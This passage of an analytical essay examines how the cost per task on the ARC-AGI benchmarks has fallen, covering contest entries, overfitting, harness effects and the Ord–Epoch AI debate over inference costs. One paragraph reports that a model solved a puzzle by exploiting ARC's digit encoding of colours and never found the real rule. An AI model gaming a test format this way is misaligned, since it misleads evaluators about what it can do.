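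Frieder also recorded the agents' work and used it for reinforcement learning. For each contest, one of the selected submissions used the resulting weights. The same approach scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a single larger chip and nine hours. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, so they can continue when a game no longer fits in the model's working memory.

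Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. Nguyen and Trinh's results support this. They used the same model and chips as Frieder, and also pruned the model and gave it a tool for checking programs, but their best score was 30 points lower.

Their work with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, shows how much the use of time can matter. It generated about 490 tokens per second on the four chips:

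```
490 tokens × 43,200 seconds           = about 21 million tokens
21 million ÷ about 340 test grids     = about 62,000 tokens per grid
$48 ÷ 21 million tokens               = about $2.30 per million tokens
```

Nguyen and Trinh kept the cost per task low by making better use of a limited supply of tokens, not by using cheap ones. The tokens cost $2.30 per million, about eight times DeepSeek V4 Flash's list price. They gave every grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second, limited how long the model could think, and had it write a program that they could check on the demonstrations. These changes produced most of the rise in score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and further training produced the rest. The foundation had measured the original model at about 42% and $0.45 per task with no time limit.

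### What the cost per task leaves out

The systems used different test sets, and their costs cover different things:

| System | Test set | Score | Cost per task | Training included in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2026 winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | about $0.20 | Only during the run |
| Frieder | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 87.22% | about $0.20 | None |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 | On each puzzle |
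| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | about $31 | None |
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 | No training needed |
| mvakde | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.0017 | All |
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% | up to about $0.15 | All |

The costs for Chen and Frieder assume a full run at the 2025 rate, and the CompressARC cost is the estimate above.

A fuller account would add a share of everything that came before the run:

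full cost per task = running cost per task + (training + data + design) ÷ number of tasks

The upfront cost added to each task depends heavily on how many tasks a system handles. If a general-purpose model costs $10 million to train and answers 10 billion questions, training adds a tenth of a cent to each. Preparation adds about $42 per puzzle if a team spends $10,000 on a system that solves only the contest's 240 puzzles. Frieder's system has both kinds of cost because it adapts a general-purpose model to a single format.

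The $10,000 is realistic, since Nguyen and Trinh report 189 contest runs, which would come to about $9,000 at $48 each. They also built a corpus of synthetic puzzles that did not improve their best grid model. It took 55.9 hours on 14 processors to build and 26 hours on 8 processors to audit. The cost per task leaves out such expenses, even though failed experiments are part of how developers learn what works.

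mvakde argues that the foundation's chart shouldn't put these systems alongside large language models at all. A company can spend as much as it likes on training until the test puzzles resemble what its model has already seen, and the chart will show only the cost of answering. AlexNot and CompressARC avoid that objection, but their scores are also the lowest in the table.

These systems rely on people's knowledge of the task format, which is harder to price. NVARC's designers knew that a puzzle's rule usually still holds when the grids are rotated or recoloured. AlexNot's detectors encode ideas about objects and shapes that its authors expected to be useful. In mvakde's system, giving the network grid coordinates added 20 points to the score, and this required knowing that the data were grids. ARC Prize describes collecting such knowledge and building ways to check answers as "relatively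 expensive and specialized work".

Chen received about $450,000 from the contest's score and paper awards, which gives a rough sense of what that work can be worth. This is nearly $1,900 for each of the 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Contest rules require winners to publish their code, so anyone with similar puzzles can now reuse the design without paying to develop it again.

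## Does a cheaper ARC score mean cheaper reasoning in general?

The falling cost of an ARC score probably reflects, in part, cheaper reasoning in general. Developers seem to have trained models on puzzles like ARC's, which would lower the cost of an ARC score more than the cost of other work. But the cheap models have also improved on tests unrelated to ARC. No published study has measured how much of the fall in cost carries over to unfamiliar problems.

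### Overfitting without memorised answers

In December 2025, ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned the details of its training examples instead of a general pattern, so it does badly on new ones. A private test set normally exposes this, because a model can't memorise answers it has never seen. But ARC's public and private tasks are so similar that heavy practice on the public ones also helps with the private ones.

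ARC Prize's evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits, and its prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours. But while reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", using the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6. The model had clearly learned from ARC data. That doesn't show how much the data helped, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. ARC Prize said it couldn't tell how large the effect was or whether developers had caused it on purpose.

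*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce the effect deliberately. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, and software checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. The private tasks would then resemble puzzles the model had practised on, even if it had never seen the tasks themselves.

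DeepSeek V4 Flash's results show little sign of memorised answers. At max effort it solved 72 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (60%), according to ARC Prize's task-by-task results, and scored 61.4% on the semi-private set. Memorised answers would have raised the public score relative to the semi-private one. Each score has a sampling error of about 4.5 points, so the comparison could miss a small effect. It also can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which would raise both scores.

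### How practice lowers the cost

Practice can make a model try the right kind of rule sooner. Suppose it takes 5,000 tokens to test each candidate rule, at $1 per million tokens. An unpractised model finds the right rule on its 40th try and a practised one on its fourth:

```
Unpractised:   40 rules × 5,000 tokens = 200,000 tokens = 20 cents
Practised:      4 rules × 5,000 tokens =  20,000 tokens =  2 cents
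```

If both models had to stop at 100,000 tokens, the unpractised one would fail the puzzle, so practice would raise the score as well as lower the cost. On a problem with a different kind of rule, the practised model might have no advantage. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that dense enough practice could remove the need to adapt to each new puzzle.

The cheap models haven't reached the point of solving puzzles by recall alone. At two cents per puzzle, DeepSeek V4 Flash could generate about 71,000 tokens, far more than it would need to recall a familiar rule and write out a grid. Its score also rises when it reasons for longer. Practice can't explain the whole fall in cost since December 2024 either, because o3-preview was also trained on public ARC tasks. Later models would have gained an advantage from practice only if they had much more of it or if it was more useful.

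### Changing the symbols

If a model has learned a general skill, it shouldn't matter which symbols stand for the colours. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for the colours with punctuation marks and other symbols. They ran GPT-5.2 twice at medium effort on the public evaluation tasks.

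| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The average score fell by about 14 points on version 1 and 8 points on version 2, although the puzzles were the same. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the digit format. Another possible cause is that the symbols are harder for models to process, because ordinary text contains far more tables of digits than of punctuation. The experiment was preliminary and covered only one model.

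DeepSeek V4 Flash appears to gain three to five points on version 1 each time it doubles its tokens. If GPT-5.2 gained at the same rate, it would need about 7 to 25 times as many tokens to win back the 14 lost points. That increase would cancel most or all of the 25-fold fall in cost since the released o3, but the 225,000-fold fall since the preview would still be large.

The same paper shows how a model can exploit the digits. In one simple puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. It got the right answer, but the order of the numbers came from ARC's arbitrary encoding of colours. A shortcut like this can cost little to run but fail on problems in other formats.

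### Fresh puzzles

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) come closest to a direct test in *PotARCin*. They wrote 50 new puzzles by hand and compared five models' scores on them with the same models' scores on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each model attempted every task once in each of two runs. The last column shows how much more a correct answer would cost on the new puzzles if the model used as many tokens per puzzle as it did on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

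| Model | ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | New puzzles | Rise in cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64% | 1.4-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45% | 2.0-fold |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31% | 2.7-fold |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24% | 3.0-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17% | 3.7-fold |

Opus 4.6 kept the largest share of its score. Its price-adjusted token use was similar to that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini on the old tasks but about twice theirs on the new ones. If the other two models' token use stayed the same, each correct answer from Opus cost about 2.7 times as much as before (2 × 1.4). MiniMax and Kimi, the two open-weight models, kept the smallest share of their scores.

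These drops overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the new puzzles were also harder. The researchers place their difficulty between versions 1 and 2, but only from informal trials, usually with two or three team members per puzzle. The old tasks were also the easiest and most widely available in the ARC series.

Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on version 1 of ARC Prize's semi-private set and 68.8% on version 2, so as a rough guide, it should score between the two on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. It scored 64% on the new puzzles, slightly below that range, but sampling error, the low effort setting or the single attempt could explain the difference. The penalty for unfamiliar puzzles may therefore be small for Opus.

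*PotARCin* also contains a test of whether models can reuse a rule they have found. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other examples followed it, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the old tasks and 1% to 8% of the new ones. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since several fairly high pass rates multiply to a much lower one. For GPT-5.4 on the old tasks:

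```
0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 34%
```

GPT-5.4 actually passed all five tests on 47% of the puzzles, because the tests tend to be hard on the same puzzles. When a model wrote a correct program for an old task but failed one of the other tests on it, the program contradicted the model's wrong answer 79% of the time, which means the model had found the rule but failed to apply it. The study has no comparable results for people, who might also make such mistakes.

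### Cheap and leading models on the three versions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of transfer because ARC Prize deliberately made its private games different from the public ones. These are some of the scores on ARC Prize's list of results for 2026:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
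| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tie on version 1 of the static puzzles, and their two-point difference on version 2 is within sampling error. But Sonnet scores 28 times as high on the games. A buyer who compared only their static scores would learn almost nothing about how they handle an unfamiliar game.

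The scores in the last column may not be fully comparable. According to the ARC Prize leaderboard, ARC-AGI-3 results can come from either a standard harness or one that uses the provider's own memory features. The harness alone can change a score a lot, and the list doesn't show which one was used for each model.

The scoring rule also makes weak players look weaker. In a game with five levels, the first two count for only 3/15 of the score, and *ARC-AGI-3* squares the player's efficiency. A model that finished only the first two levels of every such game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score (3 ÷ 15) × (1 ÷ 3)² = 2.2%. Inkling's 2.55% may therefore understate its progress, although it is still far from Sonnet's result.

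### Narrow gains or missing skills?

The games in version 3 also test exploration and memory, so a model could be good at finding rules and still play badly. The gap on version 3 therefore doesn't prove that the cheap models' gains on static puzzles are narrow. GPT-5.6 showed the same gap in July, so the pattern isn't limited to cheap models.

Bigio and Sanders report in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that OpenAI raised a model's score by retaining its reasoning between moves and compacting long histories. The model was the same, so its earlier score had understated how well it could reason about the games.

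Recordings of failed games contain evidence for both readings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. The models often noticed what an action did but couldn't work out how it helped them win. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves by following the wrong rules. One would expect this second mistake from models that depend on familiar material.

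In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept applying the same theory and never recovered. Better memory wouldn't have helped, because the rule it carried over was false.

Small models can play the games well with specialised software. ARC Prize awarded a mid-contest prize to Tufa Labs for a small open-weight model that writes and runs Python code as it plays. Tufa later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Faisal reports that it also came second on ARC-AGI-2. Low scores for small models therefore don't show a fixed limit on what they can do. But the designers supplied part of the strategy, so the contest result is weaker evidence of what a cheap model can do unaided.

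### The case for general gains

The private tasks give some protection against leaked answers, the simplest kind of contamination. Leaks can't explain the winning contest score of 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 set, but practice on similar puzzles can, and contest entrants openly rely on it. Leaks are harder to rule out for commercial models, which run only on the semi-private set.

Progress on all three versions is stronger evidence that the leading models have gained a general skill. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. It did this by building a compact description of each game's rules and planning from it. The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much real work. Marcus (2026),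 a longtime critic of language models, also calls the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He considers the robustness of this ability the key open question and expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

Astra's success doesn't settle the question about cost, because the best evidence of general skill comes from the leading models and the two-cent score comes from a cheap one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did improve on both harder versions of ARC-AGI between its September and October releases, from 72.9% to 78.1% on version 2 and from 3.26% to 5.81% on version 3. That suggests broader progress, though it started from a very low score on version 3's games.

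Evidence from other tests is more useful because it concerns the same cheap model. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash 50 points on its index, ten more than the April version, which had the same architecture and price per token. The cost of a given score has also fallen on mathematics and science benchmarks, though usually more slowly than on ARC. Neither improvement would have happened if all the gains came from ARC practice.

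Those other benchmarks may have a similar weakness. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate reasoning in subjects where their training data is extensive and software can check answers exactly. Mathematics, programming and ARC's static puzzles all meet both conditions, so developers can train models on them. Falling costs on such tests are evidence that reasoning is getting cheaper in familiar subjects with checkable answers, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems or work that is hard to grade.

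### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use new puzzles that match the old ones in difficulty, with the same kind of human testers trying both sets. Researchers would run an older and a newer model on each set at several effort levels, then compare what the two models cost at equal scores:

familiarity factor = fall in cost on ARC ÷ fall in cost on new puzzles

If the cost fell 100-fold on ARC and 20-fold on the new puzzles, the factor would be 5. A factor near 1 would mean the savings carry over fully, at least to puzzles of this type. Repeating the comparison with new problems in another format would show whether the savings carry over to that format too.

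*PotARCin* has the new puzzles but not the matched difficulty or the costs at several effort levels. Its puzzles are also public, so future models may train on them. A larger set would help too, because a score near 60% on 50 puzzles has a sampling error of about seven points. If each doubling of tokens adds three to five points, that error corresponds to a 2.6- to 5-fold difference in cost, which could hide the effect. With 400 puzzles, the error would correspond to less than a twofold difference.

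## Is the hardest work getting cheaper too?

Matching a score that some model has already reached keeps getting cheaper, but setting a new record doesn't necessarily, because each record is a harder target than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best-scoring model became more expensive every year. ARC-AGI-3 shows both trends. The record run of September 2026 cost nearly $19,000, and by December a contest entry running on a single chip had reached about three quarters of that run's score.

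### What GPT-6 Astra's runs cost

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Each dollar figure below is for a whole run through the semi-private games, not for one task.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost of run | Provider adapter | Cost of run |
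|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The semi-private set has 55 games, so the best run with each harness works out at several hundred dollars per game:

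```
Standard harness, max effort:     $26,098 ÷ 55 = about $475
Provider adapter, high effort:    $18,817 ÷ 55 = about $342
```

ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. At $342, Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game. It also played better than most people would. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

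### Why more thinking cost less

With the adapter, every increase in effort made the run cheaper. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but the number of moves probably does. The model has to be called again for each move, and each call covers the game's history as well as new thinking:

cost of a game = number of moves × (cost of reading the history + cost of thinking)

Suppose reading the history costs 4 cents per move. A hasty player that spends 1 cent per move on thinking and needs 600 moves costs 600 × $0.05 = $30. A careful player that spends 5 cents per move on thinking and needs 200 moves costs 200 × $0.09 = $18.

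The history is long because OpenAI's models process a game's 64 by 64 grid at about one token per character, so each frame takes roughly 4,100 tokens. A wasted move adds a frame that the model may have to process again on many later moves.

Failed attempts are expensive too. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize planned to limit costs by stopping an agent after five times as many actions as humans took. A model that never works out the rules could use all of those actions, whereas Astra at max effort averaged about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

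ARC Prize gives that comparison only for max effort, so it doesn't confirm that Astra made more moves at lower settings. There is also an exception on the standard harness, where low effort scored half as much as no reasoning and cost $11,600 less. With reasoning switched off, Astra may have worked more out in its visible notes, which the harness kept. That would explain both the higher score and the higher cost, but it is a guess.

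### How much depends on the harness

At medium effort, switching harnesses raised Astra's score by 60 points and cut the cost of the run by 60%. Part of the saving came from Astra winning games it would otherwise have lost. But the adapter also helped when Astra won with either harness, using 49% fewer tokens and a little over a quarter of the time across 167 such combinations of game and effort level.

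Bigio and Sanders had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If each move returns one frame, a history of that length holds only about 42 moves.

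Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. One setting retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. The model spent less time reasoning before each action because it still had access to its earlier work.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded that its official scores use a standard setup to make comparisons between companies fair. Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately.

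The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 compared scores from different sets of games, which weakens it. OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness. If the new settings had raised that score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%.

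The harness still changes the ranking of the newest models. Faisal reports these scores from ARC Prize's December results, except for Claude's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's own list and was presumably obtained with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

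Neither account gives the cost of these runs, which is half of what Chollet asked for. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 both score about 100%, so comparing their run costs would show whether a record score on the games became cheaper between September and November.

The public chart may not fill the gap. According to its notes, it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's runs cost more.

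### From record to contest entry in three months

A high score on the games did become much cheaper by another route. The contest system that Frieder describes, which scored 75.56%, ran on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip for nine hours. Even if the chip rented for $5 an hour, the run would have cost $45. The cheapest Astra run to score above 75% cost $17,332:

```
$17,332 ÷ $45 = about 385
```

This ratio overstates the fall at a score of 75%, because Astra scored 23 points higher and might have reached 75% for less. It also compares a retail price with the cost of a chip alone. Frieder's agents could write and run code, and the $45 excludes the work of designing the system. Among cheaper general-purpose models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored under 6% on the games and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%. Someone with a new kind of game to solve in December could not have bought Astra's ability for $45.

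### Ord's case for a lasting cost

Toby Ord, who had questioned the o3 preview's efficiency, argues more broadly that if new abilities depend on longer reasoning, they bring a cost that companies can't spread over more users. A company pays for training once and can divide that cost among all its users, but it pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares two Anthropic models to estimate how much of the recent progress came from longer outputs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasons at length, and Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it from the earlier Sonnet 3.6. He fitted a line to Sonnet 3.7's scores at different output lengths and used it to estimate what the model would have scored with outputs as short as Sonnet 3.6's. He attributed any gain over Sonnet 3.6 at that length to better training, and the rest to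 longer outputs.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's. The data cover only two models from the early days of reasoning models, so they can't show whether later training followed the same pattern.

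More training might seem a way to avoid the cost, but Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that it is a poor substitute. In a chart that OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times as much computation for answering raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the 60-point gain would take twice as many tenfold steps:

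```
Through answering:                  2 tenfold steps = 100 times the computation
Through reinforcement learning:     4 tenfold steps = 10,000 times the computation
```

Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it started as a tiny share of the training budget. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had scaled it up about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the whole budget by a million, which nobody can afford. He concluded that most future gains from reasoning models would require far more tokens per answer.

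### Are agents becoming more expensive per hour?

Ord then looked for the same problem in longer work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used one of METR's charts to estimate what models cost per hour of human work. A software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 was far cheaper on short tasks but not on long ones:

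```
45-minute task:    0.75 hours × $13 an hour    = about $10
2-hour task:       2 hours × $120 an hour      = $240
```

The second task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks so long that it failed half of them, so an hour of successful work would cost about $700.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising along with time horizons. He is wary of the OpenAI figures because METR seems to have estimated them from o1's prices, and he thinks the true costs might be several times lower. He also doesn't plot hourly costs against release dates, which would be necessary to show a trend over time.

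Some of the rise in total cost isn't a problem, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes dividing the AI's cost by the human cost of the same task. If that ratio rises, the extra performance comes from spending more relative to the size of the task, but if it stays the same, the model is just doing larger tasks.

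On that measure, the records on ARC don't show a steady rise:

| Record | AI cost | Human cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 88%, December 2024 | about $4,500 per task | $0.30 to $0.60 | 7,500 to 15,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 54%, December 2025 | $31 per task | $17 | 1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, September 2026 | $342 per game | $18 | 19 |

The human costs aren't fully comparable, since the first is based on ordinary wages and the other two on ARC Prize's generous fees. Even with a human cost of $17, the ratio for the o3 preview would be about 260. The last two rows fit Ord's concern because the ratio rose about tenfold between them, but the September score was also much closer to the maximum.

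### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this, including that new abilities often need longer outputs and that the first users pay for them. But it argues that Ord looked only at the best models at the time of their release, and so missed how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper afterwards.

Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months:

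```
Fall in tokens:           43 million ÷ 5 million     = 8.6-fold
Fall in cost:             about 3-fold, so each token cost about 2.9 times as much
Fall in cost per year:    3 to the power of (12 ÷ 8) = 5.2-fold
```

Epoch AI put the general trend "very roughly" at a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost a year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the 10-fold rate, or $2,000 at the 5-fold rate. Roodman's later study of more benchmarks found a somewhat faster average, 13-fold a year.

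### Where the two sides disagree

Ord accepts that costs fall after a record is set. He wrote that buyers would have to wait for the longest tasks to become affordable, and his charts show the cost of a fixed score falling. In them, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, and GPT-5 did the same relative to o3. Epoch AI's 5- to 10-fold rate is therefore compatible with his evidence. Which finding matters more to a buyer depends on whether they need the newest ability now or can wait a year.

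Ord and Epoch AI disagree more about whether training can keep delivering these savings. If reinforcement learning is close to its limit, as Ord thinks, the number of tokens models need for the same score will stop falling, and one source of falling costs will end. Epoch AI considers his 10,000-fold estimate fragile because it relies on a few points from OpenAI's charts. It also cites a study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope of the reinforcement learning line, though with much less computation than o1 used. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's chart would cut the 10,000-fold increase to about 100-fold, the same as for answering.

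ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough test, because its record rose so quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 had set a record of 1.5% in a run that cost a little over $10,000. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about 2.6 times as much and scored 62.7%. On Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in computation for answering adds about 30 points in the middle of the range:

```
log₁₀(2.6) × 30 points = about 12 points
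```

Higher spending would then explain about 12 of the 61 points. The rule wasn't made for games, and dollars are an imperfect measure of computation, but those errors are too small to explain the other 49 or so points. Astra also scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning was switched off. Most of the gain must have come from a better model and, with the adapter, better memory.

This supports Epoch AI's view of training, at least for 2026. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train Astra, or whether the training included similar games, so the gain may have taken a lot of computation or be limited to such games. Ord's argument was also about a later period. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, in February 2026, he said he expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later.

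### What a forecast could rest on

For a score that a model has already reached, a forecast needs a starting cost, a target and a yearly rate:

years = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

Astra's $342 per game would have to fall 19-fold to match the $18 that a person cost. The wait depends heavily on which of the measured rates applies:

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Time to reach $18 per game |
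|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, token prices across the market | 5.6 years |
| 5-fold | Epoch AI, slow end of its range | 22 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman, average | 14 months |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 8 months |

The faster rates are the better guide here because Astra's score is new, and costs have tended to fall fastest just after a record. Zhu's rate also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens. Eight to fourteen months seems a reasonable guess for a general-purpose model, with a real chance of less. Ord's January 2025 forecast for ARC-AGI-1 assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, but they fell much faster.

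Costs can't keep falling at their early rates for long, though. Much of the saving since the o3 preview came from dropping its repeated attempts, which developers can do only once. Savings on games are also limited because a model has to make a certain number of moves and look at the result of each one. Astra already makes fewer moves than people do, so further savings will have to come mostly from cheaper tokens or reading less of the game history.

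Epoch AI suggests two other reasons for a slowdown. Models may need a minimum size to be good agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The contest results fit the first suggestion fairly well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while Frieder's system for the games used a model more than 2,000 times as large.

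AI may help keep costs falling. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs its models, and the model found calculations that the servers could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI says better load balancing alone "dramatically reduced" its serving costs. Customers benefit only if OpenAI passes the savings on, and it charged more for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

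Many buyers will never need to pay for the top-scoring model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Claude Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect the best models to be worth the money. For routine work, the falling cost of last year's level of ability matters more than the cost of the best model.

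None of these rates can predict what the next record will cost, because an ability that no model has shown has no starting price. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The first model to do well on it could cost more than Astra did, even if matching Astra's score on the games is cheap by then.
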